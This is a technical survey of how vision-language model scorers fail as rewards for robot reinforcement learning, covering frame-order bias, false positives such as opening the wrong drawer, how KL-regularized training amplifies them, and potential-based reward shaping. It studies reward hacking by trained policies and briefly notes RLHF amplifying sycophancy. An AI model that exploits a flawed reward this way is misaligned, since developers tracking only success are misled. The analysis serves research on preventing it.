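If the input includes all the frames in order, the model can estimate progress correctly in a successful demonstration by counting frames and ignoring what they show. It would then also give a failed attempt 100 percent at the end. A model that receives single images can't count frames, but it can use anything that tends to appear late. In demonstrations of putting a lid on a pot, the gripper is over the pot only near the end and is always holding the lid, so no example teaches the model that an empty gripper over the pot means less progress.

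Models can show the same pattern without training on such labels. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of an attempt in order and asked how complete the task was in each. The values rose steadily whether the attempt succeeded or failed. They hypothesized that models learn from videos with the frames in order, so order becomes a cue, but they didn't test this.

Their solution, Generative Value Learning, is to shuffle the frames:

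1. Take 30 frames spread over the attempt.
2. Give the model the instruction and the first frame, labelled as the start. Without this anchor, a video of a drawer opening could equally well be a drawer closing in reverse.
3. Give it all the frames in random order and have it estimate a completion percentage for each, with its earlier estimates still in view.
4. Put the estimates back into the original order.

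A model that just counts upwards now produces values with no relation to the real order. To do better, it has to compare what the frames show. On one dataset of robot demonstrations, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.74. When the model received one frame at a time, the correlation was −0.08, so comparing frames mattered.

The method was much weaker on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board. The median correlation was 0.12, even though all the demonstrations came from people. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt also included one shuffled demonstration with the correct percentages.

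Shuffling the frames also helped to identify failures, which matters more for a reward. Failed attempts often contain repeated or irregular movements that make their frames hard to put in order, so their correlation should be lower than for successes. It was lower when the frames were shuffled, but almost the same when they were in order. Only the order of the frames changed, so this is good evidence that showing them in order had hidden the difference.

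However, the correlation is still a rough test for success. Ma and colleagues accepted an attempt if its correlation exceeded 0.5. For failures, the values were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about a quarter of them would pass. The frames of a failure can also be as easy to sort as those of a success, for example when a gripper approaches a handle, closes just beside it and pulls back empty. Training on the scores would favour failures of this kind if they are easier to produce than successes. The researchers used their estimates to select and weight demonstrations for a robot to imitate, not to train an agent by trial and error.

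Poor estimates hurt performance even in that milder use. Weighting the demonstrations by estimated progress helped on four of seven real tasks, made no difference on one, and made the robot worse at opening a drawer and removing gears. The estimates for those two tasks had the lowest correlations. The researchers suspect that the camera above the table didn't show enough detail.

OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* ranks models by this correlation, using only videos of completed attempts. A high rank shows that a model can put the stages of a successful attempt in order, but the same model could still give the highest score to an attempt that failed.

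### Adding failures to the training data

The obvious remedy for a scorer that has learned only from successes is to train it on failures. *RoboReward* tested this by training a smaller version of its model with parts of the training data left out.

| Training data | Error on all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.45 | 0.80 |
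| The same, plus successes with changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus successes cut short | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training the model without the artificial failures made it worse than not training it. Every demonstration outside RoboArena had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to any video that resembled them. RoboArena contained real failures, but all on one type of robot, and what the model learned from them apparently didn't carry over to other types.

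The artificial failures made no difference on RoboArena. They helped only on test recordings made in the same two ways, so this experiment can't show how well they prepare a scorer for real failures on other robots. The SOLE-R1 experiments provide better evidence, because agents exploited the scorer substantially more after the researchers removed failed attempts from its training.

*VLAW* reports a related error in a model that generates video instead of scoring it. Given a starting image and a series of robot actions, the model predicts what the camera will record. After training on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had really failed, so its video might show a robot picking up an object it had missed. After further training on the robot's own attempts, which included many failures, this happened only once, though the model also correctly predicted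 slightly fewer of the 30 real successes (26, down from 28). A scorer could have judged the earlier videos accurately and still rewarded actions that fail on a real robot.

Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing one factor at a time, but others are supported only by an argument or a few examples.

| Cause | Scorers affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Captions name scenes, not stages of a task | Contrastive | Argument from the training objective; LIV's poor results fit it |
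| Simulated images differ from training images | Contrastive, possibly generative | Controlled test with more realistic colours for the kneeling humanoid; conjecture in Meta-World |
| Too ready to answer "yes" | Some generative models | Measured on labelled recordings, but the reason is unknown |
| Filling in what usually happens | Generative | Conjecture based on a few examples |
| Depth is hard to judge from one camera | Generative in the tests so far, probably contrastive too | Controlled test with a gripper at known positions |
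| Contact is hard to see | Both | Examples and hand-sorted errors |
| The order of frames suggests progress | Generative, when given a whole video | Controlled test by shuffling; the proposed origin in video training is conjecture |
| Too few failures in the training data | Any scorer trained on robot videos | Controlled tests in *RoboReward* and with SOLE-R1 |

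## Which scoring errors does training amplify?

Training amplifies false positives. When a scorer rewards a wrong behaviour, the agent learns to repeat it and collects the mistaken reward more and more often. Missed successes also lower a scorer's accuracy on recordings, as false positives do, but in training they only give the agent less reason to repeat something it did right.

### False positives in Montezuma's Revenge

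Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argued that false positives do more harm than missed successes, and tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, fetch a key and leave through a door. To control the errors exactly, they replaced the pretrained model with programs that read the player's position from the game and compared it with a written walkthrough. One program was accurate. Another also gave small rewards for merely coming near a target position. A third rewarded the steps of the walkthrough in any order. Some agents also received a curiosity reward for observations unlike earlier ones.

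| Reward from the walkthrough | Curiosity reward | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% |
| Accurate | No | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% |
| Accurate | Yes | 100% |
| Also for coming near a target | Yes | 73.3% |
| For steps in any order | Yes | 16.7% |

When agents were rewarded for coming near a target, they ended up in dead ends more often. For example, they fell off cliffs, because a falling player can pass close enough to a target to earn some reward. When agents could earn rewards for the walkthrough's steps in any order, they kept walking to the door without the key, because that was the last step and earned a reward immediately. Completing every step would still have earned the most. A false positive can therefore do harm even when it earns less than success, as long as it is easier to reach.

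Missed successes seem to do little harm only if something else, such as a curiosity reward, leads the agent to the goal. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a curiosity reward as one whose scorer misses every success. That agent always reached the goal, so they conclude that false positives do more harm than missed successes. The agent in the first row also got no reward from a walkthrough, but it had no curiosity reward either, and it never reached the goal.

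In a second comparison, the researchers removed the reward from a percentage of the rewarded positions for one group of agents, and added small one-off rewards to the same percentage of the whole map for another. The second group did worse. However, the map has far more positions than the few that were rewarded, so the second group probably faced many more errors.

They also offer a theoretical argument, which treats the score $h(s)$ of a state as an estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose the estimate never exceeds what the agent can get by taking its best next action:

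$$h(s)\le\max_a\bigl(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[h(s')]\bigr)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. This condition limits how far the score can pull the agent from the best policy. Huang and colleagues argue that missed successes leave the limit in place, whereas a single overestimate can break the condition and draw the agent towards further overestimated states. Their argument compares upper limits, so it shows that false positives could do more damage, not that they always will.

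Their proposed reward, BiMI, makes a score harder to collect by accident:

$$r=\max\bigl(\mathbb 1[p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q]-p(l),\;0\bigr)$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score for instruction $l$ and recent behaviour $\tau$, $\hat q$ is a threshold, and $p(l)$ is the share of time steps on which the score passed that threshold in the previous round of training. If the score for "climb the ladder" passed on 30 percent of steps, the reward for that instruction falls from 1 to 0.7. The agent gets the reward once per instruction.

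The researchers tested BiMI in three games with a CLIP scorer based on PixL2R. The table gives a measure that combines success rates on all steps of a game (higher is better).

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP score with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| CLIP score and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
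| CLIP score with BiMI, and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In MiniGrid, adding the plain CLIP score to curiosity made performance much worse. BiMI reversed that loss but did not improve much on curiosity alone. It added a substantial gain only in Montezuma's Revenge. BiMI was poorly suited to the survival game Crafter because players have to repeat actions such as drinking water, and $p(l)$ lowers the reward for anything that happens often.

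The threshold also offers only partial protection. Huang and colleagues set it so that about 90 percent of genuine matches pass, which limits missed successes but not false positives. They note that agents did badly in Crafter even though 98 percent of the scorer's acceptances on test recordings were correct. The fixed instructions used in Crafter also hindered the agents, so false positives may not fully explain the result. Still, such a figure can mislead because it depends on how common successes are in the test recordings. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a scorer accepts 97 percent of successes and 1 percent of failures. If half the test recordings are successes, 99 percent of its acceptances are correct. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 9 percent are correct.

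### The right action on the wrong drawer

Newer scorers are much better than the CLIP models of 2024, and Robometer is one of the best for robots. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on more than a million recordings of robots and people. The model estimates progress and the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. The researchers also trained it to pick the better of two videos, which let them use failed attempts without progress labels, and to give zero progress to videos paired with instructions for a different task.

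In one test, training on Robometer's output raised a real robot arm's success rate from 20 percent to 85 percent, while training on the output of a model from *RoboReward* raised it to 55 percent. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives for wrong-object failures, in which the agent performs the requested action on an object that the instruction did not name. The RoboReward model often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and training reinforced the mistake.

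Robometer had the same weakness. In *CRITICHACK*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ended up less open than that and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator recorded the drawers' positions, so these measurements didn't depend on Robometer's scores.

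The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The researchers then trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run. The control reward was true completion, or how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
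|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The method in the last row adds predicted progress to the reward at every step and stops giving reward for the rest of the episode once Robometer predicts success. In a related experiment, Robometer predicted success for 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of actual successes.

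These results are unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points across the five Robometer runs, but changed by −0.4 to 4.1 points across the five completion runs. Three more runs with each reward showed a similar difference.

The error also carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested three simulation-trained policies per reward on a real arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials per reward. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent after Robometer training and 10.0 percent after training on true completion. The size of the difference between the two rewards is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with true completion.

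The Robometer policies learned an exploit while their true success rose with the score, so a developer who tracked only success would have been satisfied with them. According to the test in section 1, true success rises with the score when a policy is merely unfinished, but here it rose even though the policies were also learning an exploit. Definitions of reward hacking that require true performance to fall would miss this case.

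### Why success and failure can grow together

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with another initial policy and compared each test attempt before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-drawer attempts therefore replaced ones in which the arm had achieved very little.

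A standard model of training explains this pattern. In KL-regularized optimization, the policy maximizes its average score minus a penalty for behaving differently from the initial policy. The KL divergence measures that difference, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are three outcomes with initial shares $p_i$ and scores $r_i$. Training chooses new shares $q_i$, which must add up to 1, to maximize

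$$\sum_i q_i r_i-\beta\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to each share must therefore equal the same constant $\mu$:

$$r_i-\beta\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\beta=\mu$$

Solving for $q_i$ and choosing $\mu$ so that the shares add up to 1 gives

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

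Each outcome's share is multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, and then all the shares are scaled to add up to 1. The following example starts from the drawer policy's shares and uses invented scores and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{r/0.2}$ | Share × exponential | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 20.09 | 3.45 | 46% |
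| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.55 | 15.64 | 2.21 | 29% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 2.72 | 1.87 | 25% |

Wrong-object failures double even though they score lower than successes. When a heavy penalty limits training to small changes in the policy, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. That average is 0.32 here because most attempts are failures that score 0.20. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, to explain when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

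Reducing the penalty strengthens the optimization. The next table continues the example and adds a second case in which the wrong object scores 0.65, slightly above the score for success.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Wrong object scores 0.55: success / wrong object | Wrong object scores 0.65: success / wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% / 17% | 22% / 19% |
| 0.2 | 46% / 29% | 39% / 41% |
| 0.1 | 64% / 32% | 41% / 56% |
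| 0.05 | 77% / 23% | 31% / 69% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

If successes score higher than wrong-object failures, those failures rise at first and then give way to successes. If wrong-object failures score higher, successes rise at first but then fall as the failures become the most common outcome. Luo and colleagues observed wrong-object failures becoming most common in simpler experiments. The robot's network stayed fixed, and training only chose among 24 sequences of random numbers that the network turned into movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

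Stopping training early helps little, because success and wrong-object failures both rise from the start. A quarter of the way through training with the second initial policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points.

The next table uses the formula to compare false positives with missed successes, again with a penalty weight of 0.2. A correct scorer gives 0.60 to successes and 0.20 to everything else.

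| Errors | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 7% | 33% |
| Half of all successes score 0.20 | 47% | 9% | 44% |
| Wrong object scores 0.55 | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| Both | 33% | 37% | 31% |

In this example, both errors reduce success by about the same amount, but only the false positive teaches the policy to open the wrong drawer. When both errors occur, missed successes make this worse because they remove much of the advantage that successes had. A scorer that rejects many real successes therefore isn't automatically safe.

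In these examples, all attempts with the same outcome get the same score. Real scores vary within an outcome, so the formula uses the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the attempts with that outcome. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high scores can dominate this average when optimization is strong. Suppose 95 percent of wrong-object failures score 0.2, the other 5 percent score 1.0, and all other attempts score 0.3. The failures average only 0.24, so weak optimization makes them rarer. But with $\beta=0.1$, their multiplier is about 1,108, against 20 for everything else, so they become more common. Comparing average scores can therefore miss rare false positives that strongly affect training.

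### Why overall accuracy hides the error

Robometer separates successes from failures well overall on the initial policy's attempts, but it does barely better than guessing when the failures are wrong-object failures. Its AUROC, the measure from section 5, is 0.850 for successes against all failures and 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures alone.

Both figures can be right because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let $w$ be the share of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, and let each $A$ be the AUROC of successes against the failures named in its subscript:

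$$A_{\text{all}}=w\,A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, a share of $w = 0.17$. The AUROC was 0.539 between successes and wrong-object failures and 0.914 between successes and other failures, which gives an overall AUROC of $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.85$. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. The many attempts in which the arm achieved little make the scorer look accurate, and they also lower the average score that a wrong-object failure must exceed.

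To diagnose Robometer's errors, Luo and colleagues scored the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. So the scorer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it didn't connect the words "top" and "middle" with the right drawers. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Subtracting the score for the top-drawer instruction from the score for the middle-drawer instruction therefore didn't help, and it ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

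Robometer's training may explain this. Its mismatched examples came from other tasks, and a model can reject many of these from the action or scene alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. This suggestion is plausible, but they didn't train a scorer this way.

### Predicting the error before training

The formula needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so a developer can use it before training:

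1. Run the initial policy without changing it.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the scorer.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more frequent.

The last step requires judging which attempts compete. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so it is compared with all of them. In Luo and colleagues' second task, a simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy usually picked a cube by its position, so making one position more likely made the other less likely, and wrong stacks competed directly with correct ones.

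Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase if an almost identically coloured decoy stood in the second position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the decoy in the second position was sometimes blue, because Robometer gave blue stacks low scores and the policy applied the same position preference to both colours. All three predictions were correct. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the first arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks even in the first arrangement.

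The next table gives the check for these and the other main experiments, including two with a repaired reward described below.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing attempts | Wrong-object failures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
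| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, similar decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, similar decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, similar or blue decoy in second position | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

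The check predicted correctly in all nine cases, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. However, the nine cases involve only two tasks and three initial policies. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. If no simulator can label the attempts, a person can label them by watching the videos.

Using the wrong comparison would have made at least one prediction incorrect. With the similar decoy in the first position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts together averaged 0.34. The drawer task's comparison would have pointed to an increase in wrong stacks, but they disappeared. A developer with a new robot might not know whether its policy picks objects by position, and therefore which comparison to use.

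The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. The main experiments limited the size of each update instead of subtracting the exact penalty in the formula, and training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. To test the formula, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. For a reward from a classifier trained on simulator labels, it predicted a 33-point increase in success, but the actual increase was 16 points.

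A more basic limitation is that someone has to think of the failure and label it, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to measure. If a failure is absent from the initial attempts, its share is zero, and multiplying that share by any number still gives zero. The robots in the SOLE-R1 experiments started from random actions, and the NetHack agent learned to wait beside a monster only after it became good at surviving. A check on their earliest attempts would have shown few of the failures that training later produced.

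### Putting the other drawers back

A wrong-object failure scores well because an object that the instruction doesn't name has moved in a way that looks like progress. Luo and colleagues remove this movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, their program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, and renders the images again. The arm and the named objects stay where they were in each frame. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the one named, the new images show the upper drawer still closed.

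The repair lowered the average score of the initial policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but that of its successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. After training on the repaired reward, success at the drawer task was 14.1 points higher and wrong-object failures were 1.9 points higher, about the same as after training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the problem, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained on Robometer. These trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a change in conditions could have affected the comparison.

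Two further experiments help explain why the repair works. When the researchers rendered the images a second time without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased, so the extra rendering does not account for the repair's effect. In the other experiment, they gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, it had nudged another drawer that far, so those attempts would have earned no reward under this rule.

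The repair needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore and alter a scene, but unlike the check, it needs no labelled outcomes. A robot that learns directly in a real kitchen has no such simulator, although a policy can train with the repair in simulation and then move to a real robot, as the drawer policies did. The list may also be hard to write. "Clear the table" doesn't mention the cups and plates that have to move, and a robot may have to push a box aside to reach the cup it was told to fetch. Moving the box back could leave it overlapping the arm in the new images, and it is unclear what score such a scene would get.

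The repair also hides damage from the scorer. If the arm opens the right drawer but knocks over a glass, the new images show the glass upright, and the attempt earns full reward. The repair does not help with false positives that involve the named object itself. If the arm is holding a lid above a pot, the new images still show the lid there, so a scorer that mistakes it for a lid on the pot will make the same mistake again.

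## Does the way a score is paid out create the incentive to exploit it?

An agent can learn to leave a task unfinished even when the finished task scores highest, because training raises the total reward over an episode, not the best score reached in it. A good but lower-scoring state can give more total reward if the agent reaches it sooner and stays there. We can call this loitering. It is easy to confuse with a false maximum, in which a wrong state scores higher than the finished task.

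Here is an example with invented numbers. An episode lasts 100 steps, without discounting, and the scene scores 0.20 at the start. One policy spends 10 steps at 0.20 and then holds the lid just above the pot, which scores 0.30. Another spends 60 steps at 0.20 and then has the lid properly on the pot, which scores 0.32. If the agent receives the score at every step, the totals are

$$10\times0.20+90\times0.30=29.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 60\times0.20+40\times0.32=24.8$$

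The near miss earns more reward, and finishing would earn more only in episodes longer than 310 steps. If the agent instead receives only the change in score from start to end, finishing earns more, at 0.12 against 0.10 for the near miss. But if the hovering lid scores 0.33, it earns 0.13, and rewarding the change in score also favors the wrong policy.

Some tasks require the agent to stay in one state, as with the kneeling humanoid in section 2. Giving the score as reward at every step suits such a task, whereas rewarding changes in the score would give full reward to a humanoid that knelt only at the last moment.

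### Paying for change

An agent that earns reward for progress must also lose reward for going backwards, or it can earn reward by moving back and forth. Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 example in a set of university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step costs 1 and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

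Subtracting the old score from the new one removes this incentive, but only without discounting. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, a system for training robots on a model's progress estimates, work out what happens when later rewards count for less. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the score of state $s$. If the reward is $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, the discounted total over an endless episode is

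$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The rest is again the score at every step, multiplied by a constant, so the same policies are best as before. In the lid example with $\gamma=0.99$, the near miss earns $0.10\times0.99^{10}=0.090$ and the finished task earns $0.12\times0.99^{60}=0.066$, so the agent again gets more reward by loitering than by finishing.

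Potential-based shaping corrects this by discounting the new score before subtracting the old one:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The score in this role is called a potential. Over three steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\bigl[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\bigr]$$

Everything cancels except the first and last potentials. For an episode of $T$ steps,

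$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The route between start and end no longer matters, so the agent can't gain by circling or by waiting in a good state along the way.

### What does the guarantee cover?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding $F$ to a task's reward leaves its best policies unchanged. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives

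$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb E\Bigl[R+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This is the same equation for a task with reward $R+F$, so the highest return in that task is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The proof works for any potential, including one from a scorer that is completely wrong. Ng and colleagues also show that any other added reward may lead to worse policies without further assumptions about the task.

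The guarantee covers which policies are best but not how quickly an agent finds them, so a bad potential can still send an agent in the wrong direction for much of its training.

In episodes of finite length, the potential must also be zero at the end, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the total and rewards the agent for where it stops. Suppose finishing the lid task earns a true reward of 1, the hovering lid scores 0.33, and a developer multiplies all scores by 200 before using them as potentials. Without discounting, the hovering lid earns 26 and the finished task earns 24 + 1 = 25. If the last potential is zero, the totals are −40 and −39, so finishing the task earns more.

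### When the scorer is the only reward

Most agents in the earlier sections had no true reward. With $R=0$, all policies are equally good and shaping keeps them equally good, so the guarantee holds but is of no use. If the last potential is zero, both lid policies earn exactly −0.20, as does an arm that never moves.

A developer can leave the last potential in place, which gives the agent something to learn from. In episodes of fixed length, this is equivalent to rewarding the final score, so the agent has the same incentive to reach a false maximum. Schroeder and colleagues therefore gave up no guarantee of true success when they tried potential-based shaping but kept the absolute progress estimate instead.

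Tan and colleagues do add a reward for completion, but it also depends on the scorer. The agent receives 1 when the scorer's progress estimate reaches 0.95, plus the shaping term. The theorem then preserves the policies that are best according to those estimates. If the scorer gives 0.97 to a lid hovering over a pot, the agent still earns the completion reward.

*Tev* (2026), which presents environments for training agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up the guarantee. It rewards differences in a progress potential so that attempts that get further earn more, even if they fail. The potential equals 1 only when a separate verifier accepts the result, so any accepted attempt outscores any rejected one. This rules out a false maximum as long as the verifier is right, so the verifier must be more trustworthy than the progress score.

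### One payment, a threshold or an early end

The next table shows the lid example with other ways of turning the score into reward. The threshold is 0.31, and only the last row uses discounting, with $\gamma=0.99$.

| Payment | Near miss scoring 0.30 | Finished task scoring 0.32 | Near miss scoring 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score at every step | 29.0 | 24.8 | 31.7 |
| The final score, once | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
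| 1 for every step above the threshold | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| The score at every step until it passes the threshold, which ends the episode | 29.0 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 on passing the threshold, which ends the episode | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Giving the reward only once, at the end of an episode, stops an agent from collecting reward for false positives during the episode. But the agent still gets the reward if it ends in a state that the model wrongly accepts, and it gets no guidance before then. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* rewarded agents this way in most of its experiments, and they still learned poorly with the original instructions.

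A threshold removes the reward for near misses that score below it. Here it has to fall between 0.30 and 0.32, so a little noise in the scores would make it fail. If the near miss scores 0.33, no threshold can accept the finished task and reject the near miss. At a threshold of 0.29, both states pass and loitering gets worse, because the near miss earns 90 and the finished task earns 40. A threshold also hides partial progress, which makes a signal-limited failure more likely.

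Ending the episode when the scorer declares success prevents the agent from collecting more reward in the accepted state. But if the agent gets a positive score at every step, finishing early means losing the reward from the remaining steps. In the fourth row, an arm that does nothing for 100 steps earns 20.0, while one that puts the lid on the pot earns 12.3. A single reward at the end avoids this problem, but with discounting, the agent earns the most by going to whichever accepted state it can reach first. The episode also ends there, so an agent that gets credit for holding the lid above the pot never experiences what happens when it lowers the lid.

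A similar rule stops the reward once Robometer predicts success. It did not prevent wrong-object failures in the drawer experiments, where the scorer accepted most of them. Dividing a reward by the number of times it has occurred, as in the NetHack experiments, also protects against loitering, but it suits separate events better than continuous scores.

### Experiments that change the payment

No published experiment seems to compare all these forms using the same frozen scorer. Müller and Kudenko made a similar comparison for potential-based shaping. They had small vision-language models compare pairs of images from a simulated robot's training, then trained a reward network on the models' preferences. One group of agents received the network's output directly as reward, and another received shaping rewards that used the output as a potential. Both groups also received a true reward of 1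 for each step the object was in its goal position.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Output added directly | Output used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Helped | Helped |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Helped | Helped |
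| Open a door | 48.5% | Worse than the true reward alone | Helped slightly |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Worse than the true reward alone | Helped slightly |

Always choosing the first image would have been correct 49.5 percent of the time, so the scorer had learned nothing useful about the door or the drawer. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether using the score directly as the reward was safe. Doing so did harm on the burner task, where 70 percent of comparisons were correct, and helped on the window task, where 55 percent were correct.

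Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer to every comparison in the door task. Over 20 runs, agents that received the resulting score as a potential learned more slowly at first but eventually did better than agents with the true reward alone. The researchers suggest that even misguided shaping made the agents explore more efficiently. They ran this test only with shaping, so it doesn't show how agents would have done with the wrong answers as a direct reward.

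The two groups did not use exactly the same scorer, because each run fitted its own network to images from its own agent. The results are also curves of true reward, which don't show whether the failing agents were loitering, had found a false maximum or were distracted. All of these agents, like those trained with FuRL, had a reliable success signal.

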